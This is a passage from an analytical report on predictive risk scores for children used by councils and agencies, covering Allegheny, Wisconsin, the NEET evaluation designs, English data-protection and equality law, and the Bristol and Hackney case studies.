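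These results are moderately favourable, but the main measure of accuracy was largely another staff decision, like Leicestershire's triage labels. The study did not establish whether fewer children were harmed. A comparison over time can also reflect other changes in the county, such as new managers or different kinds of calls. In December 2018, the county replaced the version that Goldhaber-Fiebert studied, partly in response to his findings, so they do not directly apply to the later version.

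The tool's developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan, tried to answer the objection about staff decisions by comparing scores with children's later hospital and emergency visits. Hospitals record an injury whether or not a social worker has opened a case. Moon and colleagues object that services probably intervene with high-scoring families, which would affect the later visits. Successful intervention would tend to make the score look less accurate than it is, so a link between high scores and injuries is still useful evidence that the score predicts something beyond staff decisions. It doesn't show that using the score makes children safer.

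Critics including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argue that technical choices, such as which records to count and where to divide the scores, are policy choices about which families to investigate. A family cannot erase an old contact with the courts or mental health services, even if its circumstances have greatly improved. A campaigners' list of coverage, *Allegheny County DHS Decisions & Policies Regarding Rights, Services and Protections*, includes Associated Press articles on the US Justice Department's scrutiny of the tool and on concerns that it flags parents with disabilities.

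The county responds that without the tool, screeners would have to make the same decisions with less information. It says its only aim is to improve child safety. That is a fair defence of having some tool, but it does not address objections to particular records or cut-offs. The county says on its web page that the tool has been in use since August 2016, but the page is undated, so it is weak evidence that the tool is still in use in late 2026.

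### Wisconsin's effect on graduation

Wisconsin's dropout warnings also provide one of the few estimates of whether a score improved pupils' lives. Twice a year, schools received a list with green, yellow or red beside each pupil's name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The state advised schools to look first at pupils marked red, but did not say what to do for them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

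Comparing red pupils with everyone else would make the warnings look harmful, because red pupils were more likely to drop out in the first place. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A pupil whose score plus the margin of error was 78.4 got a red label, while one at 78.6 got yellow. Two such pupils should be almost identical apart from the label. With *Y* as graduation on time and *u* as the score plus the margin, the effect is:

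E[*Y*(red) − *Y*(yellow) | *u* = 78.5]

The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. They included only pupils within one point of the cut-off, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year.

| Change in label | Pupils | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
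| Yellow to red | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Green to yellow | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

Both estimates are positive, but either true effect could be zero. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports that the study found no improvement for high-risk pupils. That is too strong, because the study was too small to tell. It would have needed nearly four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points.

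The true effect is probably smaller than 4.8 points. Perdomo and colleagues note that five points is about the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. Changing a label from yellow to red seems unlikely to achieve as much, especially when schools had no set programme to offer.

The design also cannot establish whether the system worked overall, because it does not show how pupils with very low scores fared or what would have happened if schools had received no lists. If a school used the list to help yellow and red pupils equally, the comparison would show no effect even though the list was useful.

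The estimate already includes any harm from the label that reduced graduation, at least for pupils near the cut-off, but it leaves out other harms, such as distress among pupils who still graduate on time. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black pupils described their shock on learning about the system and said it felt wrong that their skin colour contributed to the label.

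Randomised trials of other American early warning systems have had only slightly encouraging results. Perdomo and colleagues describe one by Faria and colleagues (2017), with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three states. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low average grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) says these schools also had less course failure. Both accounts can be right, because a pupil can pass one more course and still have low grades overall. The schools had serious difficulty putting the systems into practice. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

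### Supporting schools or choosing pupils

Perdomo and colleagues based their suggestion of helping whole schools, without individual scores, on a comparison of two models. They trained one on everything known about each pupil and the other only on information about schools and districts, such as school size, average maths scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils whose records were not in the training data, and looked at the 11% each model rated most at risk.

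| | All information | Schools and districts only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |

About 10% of all pupils in the state did not graduate on time. On these figures, the first group would contain about 43% of those pupils and the second about 35%. Individual information therefore helps, but less than a council might expect given its cost and intrusiveness.

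The researchers also argue that the two methods would prevent the same number of dropouts. They assume that the help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by the same amount, such as five points, unless the pupil was already almost certain to graduate. Their conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, because if a pupil with a 60% chance and one with a 90% chance would both gain five points, it hardly matters which of them gets the help. But judging how much a pupil would benefit from their risk alone can give an estimate that is too high or too low.

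School-level support can include help that cannot go to one pupil, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told García Mathewson that it was a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation. Its main weakness is that it misses struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were outside the school-based high-risk group.

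English schools also differ in how many of their leavers drop out, even after allowing for some differences between their pupils. *The relationship between school characteristics and students becoming 'not in education, employment or training'* (Evans, Warburton and colleagues, 2026) covers just over 3,000 mainstream secondary schools a year for three years. The researchers counted Year 11 leavers who were known to be NEET straight away or dropped out of their next step within six months. Their model allowed for school size, disadvantage, special needs, local deprivation and selective admissions.

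| School characteristic | Difference in the number of leavers who dropped out |
|---|---|
| No sixth form | 18% higher |
| More suspensions, by one standard deviation | 7% higher |
| More academic progress between 11 and 16, by one standard deviation | 12% lower |
| Christian school | 15% lower |
| Boys' school | 20% lower |
| Girls' school | 33% lower |

The average school had about ten such leavers a year, so a difference of 18% is about two pupils and 7% is less than one. These are associations, not effects. Families who choose faith or single-sex schools may differ in ways the data do not cover, and a school with many suspensions may have more serious behaviour problems. Evans and colleagues suggest that the characteristics reflect how inclusive a school is, but they did not directly measure inclusion or pupils' sense of belonging.

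They also misread one trend, writing that the advantage of non-Christian faith schools and of schools with high academic progress grew over the three years, when their figures show that it shrank. Non-Christian faith schools went from having 46% fewer dropouts than schools with no religion to having about 25% fewer.

After the adjustments, some schools still had less than half the expected number of dropouts and others more than twice as many, although the estimates for single schools are uncertain. This remaining variation may be the most useful result for a council, which could visit the schools at both ends and ask what they do differently. A pupil-level score such as NERI would not prompt these visits because it has no term for the school.

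Selecting schools instead of individual pupils would still be a mistake in England. In 2023/24 the average dropout rate across schools was 5.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the rates follow a bell curve, the 11% of schools with the highest rates average about 12% and contain a little under a quarter of all the leavers who drop out. NERI's top 11% of pupils contained 48% of those who later had a long NEET spell. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but English dropouts seem to be much more spread out across schools than Wisconsin's.

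The two approaches suit different kinds of help. Better links with colleges, or a tour of the options for pupils whose school has no sixth form, can cover a whole year group, so they don't need risk scores. Mentoring does require a way to choose pupils, because a mentor may have only 20 places. A council could put more mentors in schools with unusually high dropout rates and let staff there choose the pupils using both a score and their own knowledge.

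### Testing whether a system helps

Evaluators need to test separately whether the support works and whether the score improves the choice of pupils. The success or failure of a mentoring scheme doesn't by itself show whether the score was accurate.

A council can test whether the support works by running a lottery near the cut-off. For example, a council with 100 mentoring places could give 70 to the pupils at the top of its final list, then draw lots among the next 60 pupils for the remaining 30. Most of the help would still go to those at highest risk, and the lottery would not take away any existing places. The council would then compare the 30 pupils who won a place with the 30 who did not.

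Sixty pupils would usually be too few. If mentoring cut the NEET rate from 30% to 15%, a trial would need about 240 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the rate fell only to 25%, the trial would need about 2,500. Several councils would have to run the same lottery, probably for several years. The result would apply mainly to pupils near the cut-off.

Evaluators can test the score by introducing the list to schools in a random order, perhaps a third of them each year. Schools still waiting for the list choose pupils as they do now, and every school keeps the same number of mentoring places throughout. The evaluators then compare NEET rates for whole year groups, because schools with and without the list will have chosen different pupils to help.

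Measuring the effect on NEET rates would need a large trial, because any benefit would be small when averaged across the year group. If the list let mentors prevent two more cases in a year group of 190, the NEET rate would fall from about 6% to 5%. Detecting that fall with a simple comparison would need roughly 250 schools, assuming that 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between schools. Comparing each school with its own earlier results could reduce that number, but one council still could not run the trial alone. The Department for Education could, but its national tool is already available to every council, so it would have to stagger the introduction of something most schools do not yet have, such as NERI scores or lists for younger pupils.

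Before the trial starts, evaluators should publish which main outcome they will measure, when they will measure it and how they will treat pupils whose activity is unknown. A mentor who keeps phoning a teenager will find out if they drop out, whereas a council may lose track of a teenager without a mentor. Mentoring could then appear to increase the number of NEET pupils just because mentors identify more of them. Using student, tax and benefit records would reduce this problem, as would making equal efforts to contact both groups.

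The evaluation should also record who received help, who refused it and what staff changed on the list. It should count harms too:

- pupils flagged wrongly, and those who say the label embarrassed or discouraged them
- teachers who lower a pupil's predicted grades or advise an easier course after seeing a score
- pupils below the cut-off who lose help they would previously have received
- extra referrals to social care that find no need for support
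- staff time taken from other work

Evaluators should report these by sex, ethnicity and special needs, and agree in advance what level of harm would stop the trial.

In child protection, a council could randomise whether staff see a score, though not which children they investigate. It would do this only for referrals where staff have a genuine choice, and would keep every existing safeguard. Staff would record their decision before any score appeared, and could change it afterwards. A manager would review every case in which the score led staff to drop a planned assessment. The council would then know how often the score changed a decision, and could track those children using outcomes that do not depend on the same staff, such as hospital treatment for injuries.

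## Legal duties when children are profiled

A council needs the legal power to produce a risk score before it tests or uses one. England has no statute specifically on risk scores about children, so the rules come from education, data protection and equality law. They apply equally to machine learning and to a spreadsheet that counts risk factors.

A hypothetical council has 3,000 pupils in Year 9, aged 13 or 14. It wants to score all of them from their attendance and suspensions, send schools the names of the 300 who score highest, and offer those pupils a mentor.

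### The power to identify pupils

The duty to identify teenagers who may drop out of education comes mostly from guidance. The main statute, the *Education and Skills Act 2008*, requires less. Part 1 of the Act, *Duty to participate in education or training*, covers teenagers who have already dropped out, and Part 2, *Support for participation in education or training* (2015 text), covers help for a wider age group.

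| Section | Whom it covers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | People past compulsory school age but under 18, without an A-level-standard qualification, who are failing to take part in education or training | Councils must make arrangements to identify them, as far as possible |
| 68 | People aged 13 to 19, and those aged 20 to 24 with special educational needs | Councils must offer the services they consider appropriate to help them take part |
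| 72 | Pupils and students | Schools and colleges must supply information on request for those services |
| 77 | The same people as section 68 | The police, youth offending teams and some other public bodies may supply information |

None of these sections requires a council to predict who will drop out. The Department for Education's 2025 guidance is inconsistent about this. In one passage, councils "must" collect information to identify young people at risk of not participating. In another, which quotes the statutory guidance at more length, they must identify those who are not participating and "should" also collect information about those at risk. Councils have to take statutory guidance into account but can depart from a "should" for a good reason.

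The invented council can probably rely on section 68, because all its Year 9 pupils are at least 13, mentoring is the kind of service the section describes, and the council needs some way to choose pupils. This argument does not work for NERI's Year 6 score, because those children are 10 or 11. To use that score, a council would need another power, such as its general duty under the Children Act 2004 to promote cooperation between services to improve children's wellbeing, which is much less specific about passing on school records.

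Under the current text of *Support for participation in education or training*, section 72 also allows a parent of a pupil under 16 to instruct the school to share only names, addresses and the pupil's date of birth. This lets the parent withhold other records, including attendance and suspensions. Pupils can give the instruction themselves from the age of 16. The Department for Education's 2025 guidance tells councils that schools should provide any data requested for a risk of NEET indicator, and its passage on section 72 does not mention the right to restrict sharing.

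The council may already have these records, since schools report suspensions and share attendance data with it for other purposes. The veto applies only to information that a school supplies under section 72, so it may not prevent the council from using the copies it already has. But a parent who had told the school not to pass on their child's record would reasonably feel cheated if the council used it anyway. I think the council should respect the instruction however it got the data.

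### What changed in 2026

The measures ministers announced in July 2026 do not require the council to score Year 9 pupils either. The official page for *Identifying and supporting young people at risk of NEET* (2025) describes the guidance as a benchmark of good practice, to be used alongside the statutory guidance on what councils and schools must do.

The improvement plans that the Education Secretary demanded from 26 councils are about tracking 16 and 17-year-olds, which is mainly section 12 work. According to *Education Secretary writes to councils over 'Phantom NEETs'* (Eichler, 2026), only four councils could account for every young person in their area. Patel cites an investigation by the news site *FE Week*, which found that councils had no record of whether 44,000 school leavers had received a suitable offer of a place. A council can fill these gaps with phone calls, home visits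 and better data from colleges, without predicting anything. It would then also have the outcome data it needs to test a risk score.

Schools may face a firmer duty in future. On 17 November 2026 Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, published the final report of his review of young people and work, *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026). According to *The Milburn NEET review* (Kenney, 2026), he wants schools to be judged on their pupils' readiness for work and "made to identify" those at risk of becoming NEET. His target is to cut the NEET rate among 16 to 25-year-olds from 13% to 5% by 2036. The report is independent advice to the government, and its recommendations are not binding until ministers change the guidance or Parliament changes the law.

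In his interim report in May, Milburn argued that warning signs are visible at ages five, 11 and 16. He wrote that schools and authorities have the data but lack "the architecture, the funding or the accountability" to act on it, according to Education Business' *Schools too focused on exams instead of jobs, report warns*. A duty to identify pupils would make schools more accountable but would not fund mentors.

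Most primary teachers opposed labelling pupils as at risk of becoming Neet, according to a survey reported in Tes' *Most primary teachers against labelling pupils as Neet risks* (2026). Rigby (2026), who works for the school trust REAch2, argues in *We can’t let labels define children’s life chances* that such a label does not help a five-year-old. Kenney (2026) reports in *Leaders 'cautious' about ‘work-readiness’ standard* that sector groups raised similar concerns about primary schools after the final report.

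The Bradford figures support the critics on labelling individual children, because nearly nine in ten of those flagged at four or five did not become NEET. Milburn shares some of their unease and writes that the term NEET "too easily becomes a label attached to a young person". A new duty could reduce the problem by requiring schools to offer early help with reading or attendance without keeping a list of children likely to become NEET.

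### Public task or consent

Even if the council has the power to run a mentoring scheme, it also needs a lawful basis under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, to process each pupil's data. The obvious choice is "public task", which allows processing that is necessary for a public body's legal functions. According to the Department for Education, some councils already use it to share information about what school leavers are doing.

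Consent has to be freely given and easy to withdraw. A parent may worry that refusing will count against their child at school, and under data protection law, consent is doubtful when the public authority requesting it has that kind of power over the parent. If 600 of the 3,000 families refuse or never return the form, the council also cannot score their children, and those families may include many of the ones it most wants to reach.

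The main objection to using public task as the lawful basis is that families can't choose whether their child is scored. A family can turn down a mentor, but the council has already scored the child before offering one. Parents and pupils have a right to object to the processing, and the council must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override their interests. Few people will use that right if they don't know about the score.

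The word "necessary" also sets a limit. The council should not use intrusive data if something less intrusive would work about as well, although a score does not have to be indispensable. Evidence on accuracy therefore matters legally. IES, for example, found that social care records added little to American predictions of problems at school. A council that wants to add those records to a NEET score should be able to show what they contribute. The invented council's two types of record are easier to defend than Council E's combination of health, benefit, social care and youth justice data.

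### Reusing school records

Schools take a register to record who is present and to follow up absences. If a council uses those records to predict which pupils will be out of work years later, it is using them for a different purpose, which the UK GDPR restricts. Unless a specific exception applies, the council must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what families would expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the pupils and which safeguards are in place.

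In 2022 the data protection regulator reprimanded the Department for Education after an employment screening company got access to a national database of learners' records and used it to help gambling firms check whether customers were over 18. Reusing data for a mentoring scheme is far closer to the original purpose, but a council should still say in writing who may see the scores and rule out other uses, such as fining parents for absence.

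The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection changes took effect in February 2026, treats some new uses of personal data as automatically compatible with the original purpose. One such use is safeguarding a vulnerable person, which includes protecting their emotional wellbeing. Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable, so a council could try to classify almost any children's service as safeguarding. For careers mentoring, I think it would be more honest to explain the connection with education.

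Attendance data can also reveal a child's health or religion, because school registers have separate codes for illness, medical appointments and religious observance. Health and religion, like ethnicity, are "special category" data, which need an additional legal condition. A model that uses only the total number of missed sessions, not the codes, avoids much of this information, although a very long absence may still suggest illness.

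The total can also count a suspension twice, once as absence and again as a suspension. Suspended days normally count as absence, so a five-day suspension adds ten missed sessions in a school year of about 380, which raises the pupil's absence rate by 2.6 percentage points. The council should remove suspended sessions from the absence figure or check that the weights allow for the overlap.

The Data Protection Act 2018 permits some uses of special category data for statutory functions and for safeguarding children, subject to tests of necessity and public interest. The Act also lets councils use data on ethnicity, health and religion to check whether they treat groups equally, as long as they do not use that check to make decisions about particular people. A developer can therefore keep ethnicity out of the score and still test the score for ethnic bias.

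### The impact assessment and what families must be told

A data protection impact assessment is compulsory if processing is likely to create a high risk to people. The regulator's list of high-risk processing includes profiling children, so a council that plans to do this must complete an assessment before it scores anyone. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the council will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the council must consult the regulator before going ahead.

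The council's assessment needs to look beyond passwords and storage to the main risks, including how many pupils the score will wrongly flag or miss and what teachers might do with the label. It also needs to consider whether a simple rule would work as well. For instance, the council could compare the pupils its score flags with all those who missed more than 15% of sessions in Year 8. If the absence rule identifies nearly as many of the pupils who later become NEET, the council will struggle to justify the extra profiling.

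Because the records come from schools, the council normally has a month to tell families what data it has obtained, where the data came from, why it wants the data and its legal basis for using them. It must also explain the right to object, in language that a child can understand. These duties do not apply where a statute expressly provides for the transfer and protects people's interests, and the council might argue that section 72 does so. Relying on this exception would be unwise, because parents cannot use their veto or object to the processing if nobody has told them about the score.

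The Department for Education's guidance suggests that councils can share destinations data with schools without first getting consent if the privacy notice covers it. The council still needs a lawful basis for the sharing, such as public task, because a privacy notice is not one. A short letter to Year 8 parents before scoring begins would be better than a paragraph on the council's website. It could name the two types of record, explain what happens to the 300 pupils on the list and give a phone number for objections.

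### When a score counts as an automated decision

Until the 2025 Act, the UK GDPR banned fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from a few exceptions. Organisations can now make many of these decisions if they tell people about them and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use special category data, so the invented council would face stricter rules if its score used the illness code.

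A decision is fully automated if no human has meaningful involvement in it. The Act does not define "meaningful" precisely, but a council must consider how far profiling determines the result. If a careers lead approves all 60 names on a list in ten minutes, an average of ten seconds per pupil, the decision looks much more like an automated one than if staff who know the pupils meet to discuss each one and can change the list.

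A job title on a form is poor evidence of human involvement. Bristol City Council's *How your data is used in modelling* tells families that a trained professional always makes safeguarding decisions. To support a promise like that, a council should record what information staff had besides the score, how long they spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the score. If staff accepted all of the last 500 recommendations, the council should find out why.

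Schools would review the 300 names on the invented council's list, but nobody would look at the 2,700 pupils below the cut-off, so the decision not to offer them a mentor would be entirely automated. Missing out on a mentor may or may not be significant enough for the legal safeguards to apply. It might be if mentoring were the only route to a college place for some pupils, but probably would not be if any pupil could ask for the same help. Letting teachers add names and letting families apply would reduce both the legal risk and the harm from missed cases.

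A child protection investigation is more clearly significant. If staff investigate every high-scoring referral by default, the council has to show that a manager really considers whether to make an exception.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted automated decision-making broadly, ruling that SCHUFA, a German company, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a credit score on which lenders relied heavily. UK courts do not have to follow that ruling, though they may take it into account. The case is a warning wherever one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, because each may assume that the other is responsible for the decision.

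### The public sector equality duty

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. These groups are defined by protected characteristics, including race, sex, disability and religion. Low income is not a protected characteristic, so comparing a model's results for children who do and do not receive free school meals is sensible but does not satisfy the duty.

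In the most useful case on algorithms, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached the public sector equality duty when it tested live facial recognition in public. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. It also ruled that the force still had to meet the duty even though the supplier wanted to keep its training data secret.

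A council that buys a risk score therefore has to consider the evidence on whether the score is fair before deciding to use it, and keep checking afterwards. It cannot just accept the supplier's word. If the score is used to offer mentoring, the council should look first at the miss rate in each group. It should pay particular attention to differences in suspension rates, since suspensions are one of the two inputs to the invented council's score.

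Small numbers can make one council's data almost useless for detecting bias in a risk score. If the invented council's pupils matched the national ethnic mix in NERI's data, about 42 of the 3,000 would be Black Caribbean, and about eight of the 42 would later have a long NEET spell. If the score missed four of the eight, the miss rate would be 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points either way.

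The duty does not require certainty, though. A council can pool results with other areas, use national data, publish the limits of its evidence and ask schools to look for pupils the score may be missing. A council that never looked for gaps would be much harder to defend than one that found a gap and explained what it was doing about it.

Using a separate cut-off for each ethnic group is legally risky. Treating one pupil less favourably than another because of race is direct discrimination, and better error rates alone would not justify it. The Equality Act allows proportionate "positive action" to reduce a disadvantage or meet a particular need. A council might be able to defend extra mentoring places for a group whose needs its score underestimates. It would have a far weaker argument for investigating that group at a lower threshold, because families would not experience this as an advantage.

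### Sharing information and a single number for each child

Sharing records about children also engages their right to private and family life under human rights law. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled against the information-sharing parts of a Scottish scheme that would have given every child a "named person" to look after their wellbeing. The court accepted that the scheme had a legitimate aim, but found that the rules on sharing were unclear and had too few safeguards, so officials could have passed on confidential information without the family knowing. "Wellbeing" is also a common justification for risk scores, and the ruling suggests that it does not entitle a council to share everything.

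The government's Children's Wellbeing and Schools legislation is meant to make information sharing more consistent. As introduced in December 2024, the Bill included a duty on organisations such as councils, schools and health bodies to share information relevant to a child's safety or welfare where this would help the recipient carry out its functions, unless sharing would harm the child more than not sharing. It would also let ministers specify a single identifier for children and require organisations to use it when handling information for these purposes. The government has tested the NHS number for this role.

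The identifier needs further regulations, so an Act alone would not oblige councils to start using it. A council should check which provisions are in force before citing them as its authority.

The sharing duty does not fit the Year 9 score well. It suits a school nurse who is worried about one child and knows that a social worker needs the information. Sending the council the attendance and suspension records of 3,000 pupils is different, because nobody is worried about most of them. Sections 68 and 72 remain the more natural route for sharing those records.

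A single identifier would reduce matching errors, but it would also make it easy to add police, health and housing data to a system that began with two school records. The invented council does not need one, because schools already give each pupil a number. Even where an identifier would help, the council would still need a lawful reason to link two files.

### Whether councils must publish details

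The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the UK government's template for explaining how a public body uses an algorithm. A record covers matters such as the tool's purpose, data and risks, and the role of staff. The government requires its departments and some of their attached public bodies to publish records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly.

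Councils can publish records but do not have to, so the invented council could use its Year 9 score without appearing in the national collection. The policy does cover the Department for Education, which has its own NEET tool. The tool's list seems likely to meet the test of significant influence because it helps determine which teenagers get support, even though schools amend it.

Even without a duty to publish, a council may still have to disclose a score when asked. Pupils can ask for the personal data the council has about them, including a score, and anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. A council can refuse to release some material, for example if releasing it would damage a supplier's commercial interests and the public interest favours withholding it. Publishing a record from the start would save effort, and I see little reason for a council not to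 do so when the formula has only two inputs.

### How the EU AI Act would classify these systems

The EU's AI Act is an example of a more specific law, though it does not generally apply to an English council scoring its own pupils. It classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are used for certain purposes, including deciding who gets a place in education and assessing what level of education someone should receive. The category also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services.

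A NEET score could fall into either group, depending on how it is used. A score that determined access to a college course would probably count as a listed use, while one that suggested whom to invite to a careers talk might not. A tool that controlled access to essential family support would be more likely to count than one that listed young people for mentoring. A system with a listed use is high-risk if it profiles individuals, even if a human makes the final decision. Its developers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design the system so that staff can oversee it. Many public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027.

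Whether the AI Act applies also depends on the method. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its introductory text excludes those that only follow rules written by people. It would therefore cover a boosted model but probably not Blackpool's count of 15 indicators, even though a wrong label from either might affect a pupil in the same way.

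## How councils have disclosed, reviewed and withdrawn systems

A council's risk score can comply with every rule on profiling and still be too poor to use. Bristol stopped using two of its three risk models in 2023, and Hackney ended a four-year trial in 2019. Outsiders know a fair amount about both systems, mostly because journalists and campaigners kept asking about them.

### What Bristol built

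In 2015 Bristol City Council and Avon and Somerset Police set up a joint data team called Insight Bristol. Gary Davies, the former police officer who led it, wanted to find families before they reached a crisis. Wilding and Burgess report his reasoning in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. A school might know that a child was missing more lessons, and the police might know that the child had just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time. Together these facts might bring in a social worker, though neither would alone.

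Bristol City Council's Think Family Database joined about 35 datasets, according to the *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report* from IICSA, the national inquiry into child sexual abuse. The datasets cover school attendance, exclusions, social care, benefits, housing, mental health and police contact. The council's *Insight Bristol* page gives the database's size as about 55,000 families. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* puts it at around 475,000 current and former residents, or nearly nine people per family. The larger figure must include many people outside those families, so residents who read only the council's page would probably underestimate their chance of being on file.

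The best-documented model scored children's risk of sexual exploitation. The team built it after a 2016 review criticised local agencies for reacting too late to a group of abusers. In an application for a policing award, Insight Bristol (2019) described how it worked:

1. Analysts gave each child points for warning signs in police data, such as going missing.
2. They added information about the child's social network, treating two people as connected if they shared at least three events, such as the same crime or missing person report.
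3. They trained a separate model on children who had a worker from a Barnardo's service for sexually exploited children. It used more than 90 pieces of information about each child and their family.
4. Each child's final score was the higher of the points score and the model's score.

For the third step, the team used each child's records from the day the Barnardo's worker started. This avoided later records, which would have shown children whose risk the worker had already reduced. But the label still depended on professionals having noticed and accepted the child, so the model learned to find children like those services already recognised.

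Bristol City Council told residents that the second model, a criminal exploitation score, only added up warning signs in police data, because there was no clearly defined group of exploited children to train a model on. The Bristol Cable reports that this score also drew on rent arrears and free school meals. The third model predicts which pupils will become NEET, defined as a spell of six months or more that starts at age 16 or 17. Davies (2020) explained that the team examined the earlier records of 17-year-olds who were long-term NEET, then searched for the same pattern among current pupils.

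According to Hurfurt's *How a police and council database is predicting if your child is at risk*, about 450 staff had access to the database in 2021 and saw risk scores from 1 to 100. The police exploitation team received a weekly list of children at heightened risk. Safeguarding leads in schools could also see scores through an app.

### How Bristol measured accuracy

Insight Bristol reported in 2019 that the sexual exploitation model flagged 94% of the children who had a Barnardo's worker, and that 69% of the children it flagged had one. The team had tested the model on the same children used to train it, so these high recall and precision figures may overstate how well it would work for other children.

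The team also counted the other 31% of flagged children, who had no worker, as cases of risk that nobody had noticed. Some may have been, but this method treats every flag as correct whether or not the child has a worker, so it cannot identify false alarms.

A year later, *Predicting Harm & Contextual Safeguarding* (Cooke, 2020) reported 92% recall and 83% precision. In 2021 the council told the campaign group Big Brother Watch that precision was about 80% and that the model had flagged around 450 children. Hurfurt, of Big Brother Watch, concluded that about 90 of them might have been wrongly flagged. That conclusion is uncertain if the council was still measuring precision against the Barnardo's group, because some of the 90 may have been exploited children whom services had missed.

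It would also mean that the other 360 already had a specialist worker. Higher precision would then make the model less useful for finding new victims. This fits what Davies told Wilding and Burgess years later, that staff already knew most of what the model produced.

In September 2020, IICSA repeated the council's own rating of the model, which was "Very Strong" for both precision and recall. It compared this rating with the much worse results that What Works for Children's Social Care had just published for other councils, and concluded that prediction should not be a principal tool for finding exploited children.

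### What the council published, and what it left out

Bristol published more than most councils, including a notice about the three models, a list of the data with the legal power for using each item, and a record under the government's transparency standard. It also consulted its elected youth council. Hurfurt strongly criticises the database, but says Big Brother Watch learned more about it because Bristol was much more open than councils that used private suppliers.

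A web page does little to inform parents who have no reason to look for it. The Bristol Cable's *Police and council defend safeguarding app after calls to stop collecting info* (2023) reports that, under the school app's user charter, schools were to keep its use "on a limited need-to-know basis". Safeguarding leads at one secondary school reportedly told campaigners that they kept the app secret from parents.

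Two campaign groups, Fair Trials and No More Exclusions, objected that police data reflect discrimination and that the app would put more children under suspicion at school. Fair Trials wanted the council to shut the system down. The police replied that the scores measured vulnerability, not the likelihood of committing a crime, and did not use ethnicity. The council said schools were already entitled to the information and the app gave it to them sooner.

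Leaving out ethnicity is a weak answer to concerns about racial bias, since free school meals, exclusions and police contact can all act as proxies for it. The council had already relied on this omission in 2021, when it told Big Brother Watch that race could not feature in the model's output because it was not an input. The police had a "bias check app", but it seems to have compared the average scores of White people and people of colour, which can be the same even when the model misses far more children in one group.

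As reported, neither of these September 2023 replies mentioned that the council had stopped using both exploitation models that May. This became widely known only when The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026) published the council's answer to a freedom of information request, which described the models as "not fit for operational use".

### Why Bristol stopped

By then the project had undergone two outside reviews. In 2021 reviewers from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote that "legality is not the same as legitimacy" and warned that the team had relied on legal powers to collect sensitive data when it should have been building trust.

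In 2023 Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the system for Bristol and for Somerset, which was planning a similar one. It found the database useful for child protection staff, who could see a family's history quickly and respond sooner, but called the risk scores the "weakest element". Bristol City Council's web page reports the praise but leaves out the criticism.

The scores had become worse because the police had stopped using Bristol's school, housing and social care data and relied on police data alone. They wanted to score children across all five council areas in the force's territory, but could not get the other councils to agree to share their records. One member of staff complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring below burglars. Another had been checking each name on a list of 30, but more or less gave up because it took so much time.

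Staff noticed the problem. A routine check of how many known victims the model flagged each month would probably have revealed it much sooner and shown that the number fell after the data changed.

Social Finance wanted to test the models but could not find the source code or the list of variables. Wilding and Burgess report that neither the council nor the police seems to have kept any record of the decision to stop. Davies says the effect on children was minimal, because staff did not understand or value the scores. But in an award application, his own team credited the risk scores with a "key role" in allocating support to families in 2017–18, when 243 cases went to key workers. Without the records, nobody can check which account is more accurate, or find the children whom a low score might have harmed.

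The database, the school app and the NEET model are still in use. According to Bristol City Council's *Insight Bristol Privacy Notice*, teams use the model's results to offer work experience, career coaching and help with the move from school. Christine Townsend, who chairs the council's children's committee, says the model is the only predictive analytics the current administration uses. The council's web page about the model gives no error rates.

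### Hackney's trial with Xantura

Hackney bought the Early Help Profiling System from Xantura, a private company. Community Care reported that the system was meant to find children at risk of maltreatment early enough for voluntary support to work, in some cases before the family had met any statutory agency. It originally listed the 20 most at-risk families who had no social worker, with a score and a summary of the reasons for each. CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System* reports that Southwark and Thurrock also tried it.

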